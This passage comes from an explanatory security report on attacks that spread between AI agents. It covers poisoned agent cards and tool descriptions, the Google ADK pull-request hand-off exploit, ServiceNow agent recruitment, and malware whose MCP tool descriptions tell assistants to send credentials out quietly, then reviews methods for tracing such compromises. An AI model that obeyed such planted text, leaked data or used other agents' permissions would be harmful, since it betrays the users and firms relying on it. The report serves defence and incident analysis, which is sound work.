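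A poisoned memory can also reach agents that never exchanged a message with the one that wrote it. In *MAPLE-Guard*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which an agent's private note can move into a shared store, where another agent later retrieves it. They tested a guard on a simulated task of choosing actions in apps. When the guard checked notes only at retrieval, poisoned memories caused damage in 21.6% of cases on average. Adding checks when agents wrote, shared or reused a note reduced this to 0.1%. The guard learned partly from feedback based on the benchmark's correct answers, so it would probably work less well in ordinary use.

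### The "sleeper cell" claim

Solo.io argues that spread in both directions creates a "sleeper cell" effect among the agents. There is good experimental evidence that planted content can lie dormant. In Ahn and Chang's tests, a planted claim had no effect during the task that introduced it but changed a later answer when the attacker was absent. Unit 42's demonstrations and Liu and colleagues' A2A results also support the claim that influence spreads backward.

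The evidence is weaker for a group of agents that infect one another. Unit 42's attack stopped at the financial assistant, and Ahn and Chang's agents debated the same question instead of delegating work. The word "cell" also suggests several compromised agents acting together, which neither experiment had.

Spread can also fail completely. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes extensive automated searches for text that would spread between agents on a simulated social network, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The searches found nothing that infected an agent at the second hop. According to the paper, other posts distracted the agents, which were also much more sceptical of text retrieved from social media. An orchestrator reading a reply to its own request has fewer distractions and is probably less suspicious, so this result may not apply to delegation.

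None of these studies traced an instruction from an agent card into long-term memory. A direct test of Solo.io's claim would need to remove the card after the orchestrator had read it, then check whether the instruction reappeared in an unrelated chain.

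## What has been found in deployed systems

Anyone can fetch a public agent card, so researchers can check whether people are already publishing poisoned ones. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did this by requesting a card from each of 36.1 million registered domains, taken from the March 2026 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. After discarding files that lacked one or more of the eight mandatory fields, they had 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

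Two annotators independently labelled each of the 310 cards as benign, suspicious or malicious, and they agreed on 300 (96.8%). Most cards were benign, so two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still good at 0.804. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious, and the annotators settled them by discussion. The final count was 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

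The annotators judged only the text of each card, so an agent whose card they labeled benign could still steal everything it receives. They could also have labeled an honest firm's card suspicious because of exaggerated marketing language.

### The malicious card

The malicious card promoted an agent called Einstein. Its description claimed 94.7% accuracy and the widest protocol support in the industry. It also said that Einstein should come first whenever the reader recommends crypto agents or tools for analysing blockchains. That sentence had no command verb, so it looked much like the advertising around it. The owner may have seen it as search engine optimisation for AI.

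Guirao Aguilera and colleagues classify the card as ranking manipulation. It isn't a shadowing attack, because the provider benefits only if an orchestrator picks Einstein. The crawl didn't test the card on working orchestrators, so it provides no evidence that the sentence ever led an orchestrator to pick Einstein.

### What the crawl could miss

The crawl covered registered domains, so it would apparently have included a company's main address but not a subdomain set aside for its agents. Requiring all eight fields of version 1.0 may also have excluded some cards written for earlier versions of the protocol.

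More importantly, many agents have no public address. A company's internal agents are usually behind its firewall, and a private registry shows its cards only to members. Crawlers also can't see the extended cards that some agents offer to logged-in clients. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by LangChain, a maker of agent-building software, in which 57% of professionals reported having agents in production. Many of those agents won't use A2A, but the contrast with 310 public cards suggests that crawlers miss most agent activity.

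It is hard to know whether hidden cards are more or less dangerous. A company has little reason to poison its own internal agents. A shared registry is a more attractive target, because a poisoned card on an obscure domain does nothing until somebody adds it to a system. An attacker would therefore put more effort into getting the card listed than into publishing it. The attacker could also serve a harmless card to crawlers and a poisoned one to real clients, or replace the card after a registry had approved it.

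The crawl also left out MCP tool descriptions, which provide most of the experimental evidence on shadowing. One malicious card in 310 is therefore a useful first count for a small public population, but not an estimate of how common card poisoning is across all agents.

### Agents that recruit other agents at ServiceNow

Researchers have also found that agents in real products can pass harmful instructions to one another. An early case involved Now Assist, the AI platform of the business software company ServiceNow. Its agents can discover one another and work together on a task.

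AppOmni, a company that sells security for business software, describes how its researcher Aaron Costello instructed a seemingly harmless Now Assist agent to recruit more powerful ones. The recruited agents could create, read, change and delete records, and email their contents to outside addresses. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings.

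The case somewhat resembles a shadowing attack, because the attacker used one agent to misuse the permissions of others. But the attack began with an instruction to the harmless agent, not with a poisoned description. Discovery mattered only afterwards, when that agent needed to find other agents with the right abilities.

### The Google ADK repository

Lisichkin (2026), in *I'll Just Call You*, describes a similar weakness in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), which developers use to build agents. Lisichkin works for the security company Pillar Security. The repository had some agents that responded to anyone and others that only trusted project members could call. The attack used an agent of the first kind to reach one of the second:

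1. A stranger opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and adds a note for the agent that sorts incoming requests.
2. This triage agent reads the note as part of its job, which is to check requests against the project's rules, label them and comment on them.
3. The agent posts a comment that begins with the phrase for calling a more privileged agent. The system accepts the comment because the triage agent posts from an account with the status of a trusted collaborator.
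4. The system passes the rest of the comment to the privileged agent as its instructions.

The access check identified the account that posted the comment but not who supplied its text. The Payer in the invoice pipeline has the same problem.

Lisichkin's first attempts failed because the triage agent ignored text unrelated to the project's rules. It made the hand-off once he presented it as a routine step for that type of change. The poisoned Translator card uses the same kind of disguise.

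The privileged agent could run any command on its host machine because its configuration didn't restrict its tools. An attacker could use it to steal an access token and rewrite project members' comments. They could also submit an approving review as GitHub's automation account, making a malicious change appear to have been reviewed.

Soon after this discovery, Google added new agents to the repository, and Lisichkin found a second route.

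| | Reported 2 June 2026 | Reported 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent open to strangers | Triage agent for pull requests | Agent that analyses issues and pull requests |
| Agent it could set off | Privileged agent that answers project members' requests | Agent that writes code to fix issues |
| What an attacker could steal | A token for editing issues and pull requests | The collaborator account's long-lived token, a Google API key and a Google Cloud key |
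| Google's response | Hardened the repository but paid no reward, because a person still had to merge the change | Removed the affected workflows, but considered the impact reduced because code passed through another internal review |

The code-writing agent had a filter that allowed only commands beginning with `git` or `gh`. This gave little protection, since `git` can launch other programs. Lisichkin couldn't establish how much an attacker could have done with the stolen credentials. Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, within a project dedicated to managing GitHub.

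Pillar Security calls this the first real-world case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The weakness was real, and Google's changes to the repository support that, but Lisichkin tested the hand-off between agents in a replica, using his own accounts. Another researcher had already made the triage agent on the live repository print a harmless marker, which demonstrated only the first part of the attack. Lisichkin also sent Google a log of other people's injection attempts on the live repository, though some of those people may also have been researchers. AppOmni's ServiceNow finding came earlier, so whether this case was the first depends on what counts as a production system.

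In both routes, the attack entered through a pull request or an issue, not an agent card or tool description. The case is good evidence that an instruction can spread from one agent to another in software a major company used, but it provides no evidence that a published description can start that spread.

Incident databases can make cases like this look more alarming than they are. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) states that the flaws led to a breach of obligations, although the exploit was a researcher's demonstration. The AI Agent Index lists the ServiceNow case more carefully, as "risk research, not an incident report". A count of database entries would mix such research findings with attacks on real victims.

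### Mohiuddin's disclosures

The security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argues that the connections between agent protocols create a further danger. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) describes an attacker who gets in through one protocol, exploits the trust between components and then gains abilities available only through another. It presents three scenarios:

- An attacker moves from MCP to A2A when an agent misled through its tools delegates work to an agent that trusts it.
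- An attacker moves from A2A to MCP by impersonating an agent and introducing new capabilities.
- Text that enters the context through one protocol changes what an agent does through another.

The last of these is broad enough to include shadowing. For example, a sentence in an A2A card could change how an orchestrator uses an MCP tool.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an Internet-Draft, describes a longer chain. An agent reads an injected instruction and calls a tool connected to an internal service. It then delegates a task to another agent, which inherits its trust and negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The steps are plausible, but the draft reports no experiment in which an instruction completes the whole chain. It also describes a scanner for vulnerable MCP servers, which had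 been tested only on purpose-built examples.

#### What Google and Rapid7 fixed or rated

*ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from October, links this argument to two published vulnerabilities. One was in Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to data sources, and the other in an MCP server for exporting data from the security company Rapid7.

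Google acknowledged the Toolbox flaw and credited Mohiuddin with finding it. According to Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the software followed web redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could supply a web path that redirected the Toolbox to an internal service outsiders couldn't reach directly. Google gave the flaw a severity score of 8 out of 10. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Antipov reports that version 1.5.0 fixed it.

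The Rapid7 flaw scored only 2.7. It let an attacker insert data into a database-style query, which is also an old kind of software error.

Neither flaw requires one agent to persuade another. In the Toolbox case, a malicious prompt could lead a model to supply the dangerous path, but Google says an attacker could also supply it directly, so the flaw would have existed even if the model had been immune to prompt injection. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation of the flaw as "none" in its assessment of 31 July 2026.

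Google's acknowledgement confirms that Mohiuddin found a serious vulnerability in a component that agents use, but not that Google's agents had infected one another or that a poisoned description was involved.

#### A new kind of attack or a familiar one

*Protocol Pivoting* presents the idea as a new class of attack. The draft that followed in June uses the more modest term "lateral-movement pattern" and acknowledges related work on movement within MCP. Lateral movement is an established security term for an attacker's progress from one compromised system to others.

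The argument for a separate class is that a security team that tests each protocol separately can miss the danger of using them together. The MCP server may handle a tool call correctly and the A2A agent may accept a task from a properly identified client, yet together they give a stranger's instruction more power than either team intended.

However, each step already has a name: the instruction gets in by prompt injection, and the trusted agent then becomes a confused deputy. The Toolbox flaw belongs to a class of web vulnerability that also occurs in systems without AI. "Protocol pivoting" is probably best treated as a name for a combination of known attacks. The new name isn't evidence that models have a new weakness, but defenders have a practical reason to test the combination.

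### Attacks by criminals

There were no confirmed cases of criminals using a shadowing attack as of 5 December 2026, based on a limited set of public reports. A successful attack could also have gone unnoticed.

The closest known case is a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE, which researchers described in mid-February 2026. Field Effect, a security company, reports that it involved at least 19 malicious packages on npm, a public library of reusable code. The packages imitated popular developer utilities and AI coding tools, and stole login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets from developers' computers and automated build systems. npm and GitHub removed the packages and related infrastructure.

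One part of the malware targeted AI coding assistants. It installed a malicious MCP server in a hidden folder and registered three tools with ordinary-sounding purposes, such as checking code for errors. According to SC Media, the tools' descriptions contained instructions meant to make an assistant send out credentials without alerting the user.

The attacker therefore reached the model through a description, after first getting onto the computer with a malicious package. This shows that attackers have used poisoned tool descriptions outside the laboratory, but not how often assistants obeyed them. The attack looks like ordinary tool poisoning, similar to the Invariant Labs experiment with the private login key, rather than shadowing.

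Adversa AI, another security company, lists a more recent campaign called Deadbugz, which spreads a malicious MCP server through pull requests on GitHub. A malicious server can do harm through its code alone, so finding one doesn't show that the attackers also poisoned its descriptions.

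## Why a compromise is hard to trace to its origin

Suppose the manufacturer discovers, months later, that an outsider has been receiving its payment summaries. An investigator opens the log for the Irish supplier's invoice and finds five entries:

| Entry | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The employee uploads the invoice and asks the orchestrator to process it |
| 2 | The Extractor returns the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account |
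| 3 | The Checker confirms that the invoice matches the purchase order |
| 4 | The orchestrator tells the Payer to pay the supplier and to email a summary to the supplier and the archive address |
| 5 | The Payer reports the payment and both emails |

The leak is easy to find in the log. The Payer sent the summary because the orchestrator asked for it in entry 4. But no earlier entry mentions an archive, and the Translator, whose poisoned card supplied the address, does not appear in the log because the invoice needed no translation. An investigator can therefore use the log to trace the leak to the orchestrator's decision, but not to identify the text that prompted the decision or that text's author.

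### What the log leaves out

Agent logs mostly record actions, and reading a card hardly counts as one. The orchestrator's software fetched the Translator's card at start-up, perhaps weeks before the invoice arrived, and included it in every prompt from then on. Even a developer who logs each download would have only one entry for the card, but thousands of tasks that the orchestrator wrote with the card in its prompt. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with MCP tool descriptions, where a poisoned tool never has to run, so there is no behaviour to monitor.

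The payment request doesn't show what caused it either. Any part of the context could have influenced it. The investigator could ask the orchestrator's model why it added the address, but the model would generate a new explanation rather than retrieve the old decision. Reasoning that the model wrote at the time is better evidence. In LevelBlue's test, for example, the host's reasoning repeated the rogue card's demand as if it were a rule. But *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that many proprietary models don't expose their reasoning, so the cause of a failure may lie in steps that no log contains.

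The orchestrator may have paraphrased the card, so the investigator would do better to search for the archive address, which must stay unchanged for the attack to work. Other attacks leave no such text to search for. If a card had caused the orchestrator to skip the Checker, the only evidence would be a missing entry.

The investigator also needs the Translator's card as the orchestrator read it in the spring. Downloading the card again may not recover that version, because the attacker may have restored the harmless one or may be serving different versions to different clients. A clean card today is therefore weak evidence that the earlier card was clean.

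Other companies hold the rest of the evidence. The manufacturer runs its own Payer and can read its log, but a longer delegation chain might pass through several firms, each with a record of only its own part. Remote agents are opaque by design, so the protocol does not require their operators to show anyone their prompts. The Translator's provider is most likely to know who changed the card, but it may have been responsible for the change itself.

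Finally, a compromise may not originate in a single text. The poisoned card might work only because the orchestrator's standing instructions include a sensible line about respecting partners' record-keeping requirements, which is harmless without the card.

### Tracing an incident to its entry point

Incident backtracking traces a harm back to the point where the attacker's material got in. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) defines this compromise entry point as the function call that first brought the malicious content into the application, and identifies it by the call's name, source file and line number.

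To use the tool Origin, an analyst needs the application's source code, the agent's log, and a list of the functions that read or write external sources, such as web pages, or internal ones, such as memory. In one incident, a research agent called GPT-Researcher produced false information. The log pointed to a poisoned knowledge base, but the code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in untrusted content, and the log ruled out only 377. Checking the rest by hand would have taken hours.

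Origin maps how data flows between variables in the code, then groups the code by function, such as recalling stored information or assembling prompts. The analyst first asks whether data can flow from one group to another, and this query cuts the map by 64–94%. A second query about particular variables then returns the possible paths from the point of entry to the harm.

Using Origin, Cai and colleagues found the right entry point in all eight incidents they investigated across five open-source applications, narrowing the candidates to one each time. They also tested whether three existing code-analysis tools could confirm the correct answer when given it. Two failed on every incident, and the third confirmed part of the path in one. Origin's results are encouraging, but eight incidents is a small sample. They recruited outside participants only to test the preparatory labelling of functions,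 so it is unclear how well other analysts would do with the tool.

In the invoice pipeline, the entry point would be the line of code that downloads agent cards. This is correct but not very helpful, because the same line downloads all four cards. Cai and colleagues run into this limit too. If the log includes the call's arguments, the analyst can identify the exact file to remove. Otherwise, the analyst can only advise the developers on what to log next time.

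Origin's scope also excludes much of A2A. Its threat model covers indirect prompt injection and poisoned memory or knowledge bases, but not attacks on the protocol between agents, supply-chain attacks, social engineering or insiders. Origin was designed for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, while an A2A orchestrator typically runs in a loop in which its model chooses the next step. Origin can handle such a loop if both the entry point and the harmful call are outside it. The invoice pipeline doesn't meet this condition because the payment request is made inside the loop, although the card is downloaded outside it.

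One of the eight incidents did cross between agents. In MetaGPT, a system for writing software, an architect agent saved a specification to disk and an attacker altered the file. An engineer agent then read it and wrote code for the wrong task. Origin traced the harm to the call that read the file. But both agents belonged to one application, and the analyst had all of its code. If another company had run the architect agent, the analyst could not have traced the harm into that company's systems.

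#### Working from the log alone

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, present a method that works from logs and doesn't need the source code. It has four steps:

1. The investigator supplies a suspicious tool call, and the software cuts the log back to the last user request before it.
2. A language model reads the agent's recorded reasoning and links each tool call to the material that informed it, such as an email or a web page.
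3. The software compares each call's action, target and conditions with what the user's request allows, and marks the calls that don't fit.
4. It follows the marked calls backward until it reaches external material, then reports the log line where that material came in.

Yao and colleagues tested a method for tracing injection attacks through logs. They mixed 600 logs of successful attacks with five months of ordinary logs, and the method found the exact line where the injection entered in 94% of cases. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it also scored 94%, while other methods scored 40–76%. The coding agent Codex, which only read the logs, scored 70%.

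The method depends heavily on recorded reasoning. When Yao and colleagues linked calls by their order in time instead, accuracy on another 100 attacks fell from 91% to 74%.

The software would probably miss the poisoned Translator card for a different reason. Step 1 discards everything before the employee's request, including the card, which the orchestrator had already loaded. Step 4 also recognises material as external only if it arrived in a tool's result. The software might correctly mark the payment request as unauthorised, but find no external source and report that no injection had occurred. It might instead identify the scanned invoice as the source, because the invoice did arrive from outside during the task.

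This gap looks fixable. Yao and colleagues also connected logs from different sessions in cases where an attacker's text had persisted in storage, and they located the injection in more than 85% of 45 cases. The same approach could connect a payment request to the download of an agent card, but only if the developer had logged the download.

### Finding the agent that erred

Failure attribution is the more general problem of using the log of a failed task to identify which agent and which step were responsible. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected before the agents continued, would have turned the failure into a success.

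Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When dataset to test how well methods identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. The dataset has 184 failure logs, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from a hand-built one, according to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). Among the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step.

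Two methods from October 2026 do considerably better. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a model to identify which earlier messages each step relied on and then judge whether the step used them properly. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the log through a language model and trains a smaller network to recognise decisive errors from that model's internal activity.

| Method | Right step, automatically generated systems | Right step, hand-built system |
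|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

Much of BLADE's accuracy comes from the model it uses. When Guo and colleagues gave that model the whole log and asked for the decisive step, it scored 50.0% and 24.1% on the two sets of logs. The full method is still wrong about half the time on one set and two-thirds of the time on the other.

ReCast scored far higher, 91.4%, on a newer benchmark called Who&When Pro, where researchers inject an error into each run. That score may overstate how well it would do on real incidents. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined two of the benchmark's systems and found that a simple classifier could identify the faulty step in 95–100% of runs by looking at each step's reasoning in isolation. In one system, the recorded reasoning stopped after the injected error in all but one of 311 runs. Models trained on those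 runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. They didn't test ReCast, but it was also trained on part of Who&When Pro and may have learned similar cues. Its results on the original dataset are a safer guide to real incidents.

Better scores would still not solve the problem in the invoice pipeline. The supplier got the right amount, so the task succeeded by ordinary standards, and the investigator would first have to define the leak as the failure. The decisive error would then be entry 4, where the orchestrator added the archive address. That is the correct result for failure attribution, but it identifies the agent that erred, not whoever misled it. Failure attribution can't identify the Translator, because the Translator took no step in the log.

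Some people might not even agree on entry 4. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that annotators can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure, depending on what they think the agents should have done. A strict reviewer might say the Payer should have refused to write to an unfamiliar address.

BLADE comes closest to examining the source of a mistake as well as the mistake itself. In one of its examples, a program correctly reports that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent introduces an error by misreading this as Honolulu and Quincy. Another of BLADE's categories covers an agent that adopts a claim without verifying it, which fits what the orchestrator did. But BLADE can only examine hand-offs between events in the log, so the developer would have to record the card's text as an event.

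### Finding the text behind a decision

Context attribution, or context traceback, starts from a suspicious output and searches the model's context for the passages that produced it. The search can therefore include an agent's card even when nobody called that agent.

*TracLLM* (2025) describes a simple approach that gives the model one passage at a time and calculates *P*(*O* | *T*), the probability that the model would produce the suspicious output *O* from passage *T* alone. This works well when a single passage contains everything the output needs, but the payment request combines the attacker's address with an amount and an account from the invoice. The model would be very unlikely to produce that request from the Translator's card alone, so the card could get a low score even though it caused the leak.

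Other methods keep the context whole and examine the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much it draws on each earlier token as it processes the next one. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses these weights to find injected text in long documents. Wang and colleagues designed MindGuard for poisoned tool descriptions, including those that alter an argument in an otherwise correct call, as happened in the Invariant Labs email experiment.

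MindGuard divides the context into parts, such as the user's request and each tool's description. It removes tokens that attract attention whatever their meaning, then squares and adds up the remaining weights between each part and the call. For each tool that the model did not call, it calculates

α = *w*(uncalled tool) / [ *w*(user's request) + *w*(called tool) ]

where *w* is the total weight between that part of the context and the call. Normally α is small, because a tool that isn't in use should have little effect on the call. A value above a chosen threshold suggests poisoning, and the tool with that value is the suspected source. For instance, if the weights were 0.3 for the uncalled tool, 0.2 for the request and 0.4 for the called tool, α would be 0.5.

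Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on five small open-weight models. Of the attacks it detected, it traced 95.5–100% to the right description. Detection was harder when the harmless calls came from contexts containing a poisoned description that the model had ignored, a realistic situation for an investigator. Average precision, which measures how well a detector catches attacks without raising false alarms, fell as low as 82% for one model in these contexts, compared with at least 94% when the harmless contexts were clean.

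This is the most direct evidence that an investigator could trace a shadowing attack to a description whose tool never ran. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model would need its provider's help. Attention is also only an indicator of influence. Wang and colleagues treat it as a useful signal but don't claim that it fully explains a decision.

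Context attribution also covers only one decision at a time. Applying it to the Payer's email would lead an investigator to the orchestrator's request, and the investigator would have to repeat the process on the orchestrator to reach the card. If the orchestrator had saved the archive rule in its memory, the trace would need another stage. With 95% accuracy at each stage and independent errors, a three-stage trace would be right about 86% of the time.

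### Replaying the run without a card

Investigators can test influence by replay: they restore the situation before a decision, change one thing and let the agents continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several proposed corrections to a step, re-runs everything after it, and attributes the failure to that step if any correction leads to success. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers other changes, including sampling a new decision from the same model, altering a tool's result and editing the history that the model sees.

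Tracing a shadowing attack requires editing the orchestrator's context. Resampling the model's decision without that edit wouldn't reveal much, because the poisoned card would still be in the context and the model would probably leak the summary again.

Suppose the manufacturer saved everything the orchestrator's model read. The investigator rebuilds the pipeline with a dummy Payer that records requests but moves no money, then processes the same invoice 20 times under each of four conditions. The results here are invented:

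| What the orchestrator has in its context | Payment requested | Summary sent to the archive address |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the poisoned card | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Everything except the Translator's card | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The Translator's old, harmless card instead | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Everything except the Extractor's results | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

All 18 leaks occurred in runs with the card. If the card had no effect, the chance of that would be about one in 600 million. The leak rates are less certain, with 95% confidence intervals of 70–97% with the card and 0–16% without it. Even if the true rates were 70% and 16%, about three-quarters of the leaks with the card would not have happened without it.

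So the card causes the leak, at least in the rebuilt pipeline. The run with the old card narrows the cause to the sentences the attacker added, since a translation service was still available in that run. In the last row, removing the Extractor's results also stops the leak, but only because there is nothing to pay, so the investigator should count payments too. Yao and colleagues criticise replay methods because they can make legitimate material look like a source of the attack if the harmful action depends on it.

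The test doesn't show that the card would cause a leak in a different system, and it doesn't identify who wrote the added sentences. The investigator must also leave the card out from the start of the run. If the orchestrator had already repeated the archive rule in its own notes, removing the card just before the payment request would leave the rule in place, and the card would wrongly appear to have played no part in the leak.

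#### Whether the replay matches the original

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should re-run the agent with only that thing changed, or use a method validated against such re-runs. They should also measure how closely the replay matches the original run.

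Their own experiment shows why. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued the run from there. Five restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position of the random number generator, and adding it removed every difference. Comparing only the restored copies with each other would not have revealed the problem.

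The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final scores were the same in every condition, so the practical effect on a real agent is unknown. Language models also complicate tracing because, as Shah points out, hosted models can give different outputs for identical inputs even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Shah proposes reporting how often a replay reproduces the original action. The provider may also have retired the model before the investigation.

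#### The cost of many cards

With four cards, testing each one separately takes only 100 runs, 20 with all the cards in place and 20 more for each card removed. A large system might have hundreds of cards, and the same test would then take thousands of runs.

| Cards in the context | Remove one card at a time | Remove half of the remaining suspects at a time | Remove every possible pair |
|---|---|---|---|
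| 4 | 100 runs | 60 runs | 140 runs |
| 20 | 420 runs | 120 runs | 3,820 runs |
| 200 | 4,020 runs | 180 runs | 398,020 runs |

Removing half of the suspected cards at a time is much faster, but it assumes that a single card is responsible. It also requires care with the cards of agents that the task needs, because removing the Payer's card would stop the payment as well as the leak. Messages, artifacts and memory entries may need testing too.

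Simpler tests that remove one text at a time can mislead when texts act together. If two cards make the same claim and either is enough to cause the leak, removing one changes nothing, so neither appears responsible. If the leak requires both, removing either one stops it, so each appears fully responsible.

Shah divides shared responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Suppose the leak rate is 90% with both texts and zero with either one alone. Whichever text is introduced second adds all 90 points, and each text is second in half the orders, so each gets an average of 45. Shah tested the calculation on an artificial three-step system in which two steps had to fail together. Those two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and the third received almost nothing. The number of combinations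 grows so quickly that larger cases need random sampling.

Rare leaks also take many runs to reproduce. If a poisoned card worked only 5% of the time, an investigator who ran the task 20 times with the card in place would have a 36% chance of seeing no leak. At the 0.4% rate that Shaikh and Montaruli measured for Claude Fable 5, the investigator would need about 750 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, although text that has already succeeded once probably works more often than average. A successful attack can therefore be harder to reproduce on a stronger model, even though fewer attacks succeed.

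### Records that would make tracing possible

All of these methods depend on what the developer chose to save. Cai and colleagues observe that developers often lack detailed logs because they can't predict which calls will matter, and because logging slows the system and raises privacy concerns. For shadowing attacks, three kinds of record would help most.

The orchestrator's software should keep the full text of every card it downloads, along with the download time and source address. Searching these copies for the archive address would turn up the Translator's card in seconds, even if the provider had since restored the harmless version. Storing only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, would show that the card had changed but not what it used to contain. A developer who pins each card to an approved version will already have a copy.

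**Full prompts.** Replaying a model call requires its exact input. Shah lists the system prompt, the tool definitions and the complete message history, and the investigator also needs the model's version and settings. Most of this repeats from one call to the next, so the software can store each text once and record only which texts each call used and their order. The model's reasoning is also worth saving when the provider makes it available. However, these records would contain every invoice and bank account the system had handled, which would make them a target for attackers. The manufacturer would need to restrict access and delete old records, even though an attack may surface only months later.

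**Signed delegation records.** When a task passes between companies, neither side should have to rely on the other's editable log. The sender could sign a short record with a private key, and the receiver could keep it as evidence of what the sender had requested. A useful record would include:

- the sender, the receiver and the time
- a hash of the exact task text
- the identifier of the earlier task, if any, that led to this one
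- hashes of all the texts in the sender's context when it wrote the task

Without the context hashes, the records would still lead from the Payer to the orchestrator and then to the employee, with a valid signature at every step and no mention of the Translator. The hashes would add the Translator's card to the possible sources of the compromise. They would also let a company commit to what its agent had read without disclosing it, then release the relevant text if an investigation required it.

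These records are reliable only if the sender's software has not been compromised, since a compromised orchestrator could leave a text off its list. A signature on the stored card would show only that someone with the provider's key had approved the wording. The investigator would need the provider's own records of who changed the card to tell whether the provider was dishonest or an intruder had stolen its key.

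## Checking cards before an agent reads them

A shadowing attack can succeed without any call to the agent whose card is poisoned, so a check made at delegation may never run. The card has to be checked before its text enters the model's context.

Someone could get poisoned text to the orchestrator by altering the card in transit or replacing it on the provider's website. The provider could also publish a harmless card and change it after approval, or the card could already be malicious when the manufacturer first reads it. Most checks address only one or two of these cases.

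### Signatures

A2A lets a provider sign its card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the procedure:

1. The provider leaves out the `signatures` field and puts the rest of the card into a canonical form, with fixed rules for the order of fields, the spacing and the treatment of default values. Two programs that process the same card then get exactly the same bytes.
2. The provider writes a short header that identifies the signing algorithm and the key. The header can also include a web address where clients can find the public key.
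3. The provider signs the header and the card together with its private key and adds the signature to the card.
4. The client puts the card it received into the same canonical form, obtains the public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a single word, the check fails.

The protection a signature gives depends on where the client gets the public key. If the client follows the address in the header, an intruder who controls the Translator's website could sign the poisoned card with a new key and supply that key's address, and the signature would be valid. A client that keeps its own store of trusted keys, which the specification also allows, would detect the change of key. Red Hat's *Who’s really calling?* (2026) describes another solution, in which the provider's software signs the card with a key tied to its own verified identity and includes the chain of certificates behind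 that key. The client can then trace the key back to an authority it already trusts.

Providers "MAY" sign their cards, and clients "SHOULD" verify at least one signature before trusting a card, but neither is compulsory. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. The A2A project's Python toolkit includes a verifier that raises an error if a card's signature is missing or wrong, so an attacker can't get past it by just deleting the signature.

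Few providers seem to sign their cards. AgentLair (2026) reports that almost no cards have signatures, but the company sells trust services for agents and so has an interest in that conclusion. There seems to be no independent count.

A signature protects a card from tampering in transit. It also protects the card from someone who breaks into the provider's website, as long as the private key is kept somewhere safer. It doesn't protect against a dishonest provider, who can sign a poisoned card. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) presents signed cards as a form of identity verification. Ghumare is more careful, advising developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

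### Allowlists and registries

An allowlist records that second decision. The manufacturer lists the providers it has agreed to work with, and the orchestrator's software refuses to load any other card. This keeps out cards from unknown providers, including the one malicious card in the crawl of public domains, and keeps the number of cards in the model's context small. But the Translator would be on the list, because the manufacturer chose it.

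A registry can check cards for many companies at once. According to the A2A Project's guide to agent discovery, a registry can enforce access controls and trust rules centrally, but A2A defines no standard interface for one. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation still listed registry work as a future task, and in September Ghumare wrote that each company had to choose its own catalogue. Registries therefore differ in what a listing means. AGNTCY (2026), a project for agent infrastructure, describes a directory whose records have signatures, policies and content identifiers that change whenever the content does. The APIs.io catalogue grades cards on whether they follow the A2A format, which doesn't show whether their text is safe.

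*Beyond DNS* (2025) describes records called AgentFacts, in which a third party can audit and sign an agent's claims and later revoke them in under a second. Fast revocation would help once someone had discovered a poisoned card. The audit would help against shadowing only if the auditor read the card's wording as well as testing the agent. Testing whether the Translator produces good English from Polish invoices would not check the sentence on payment summaries.

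### Pinning and the rug pull

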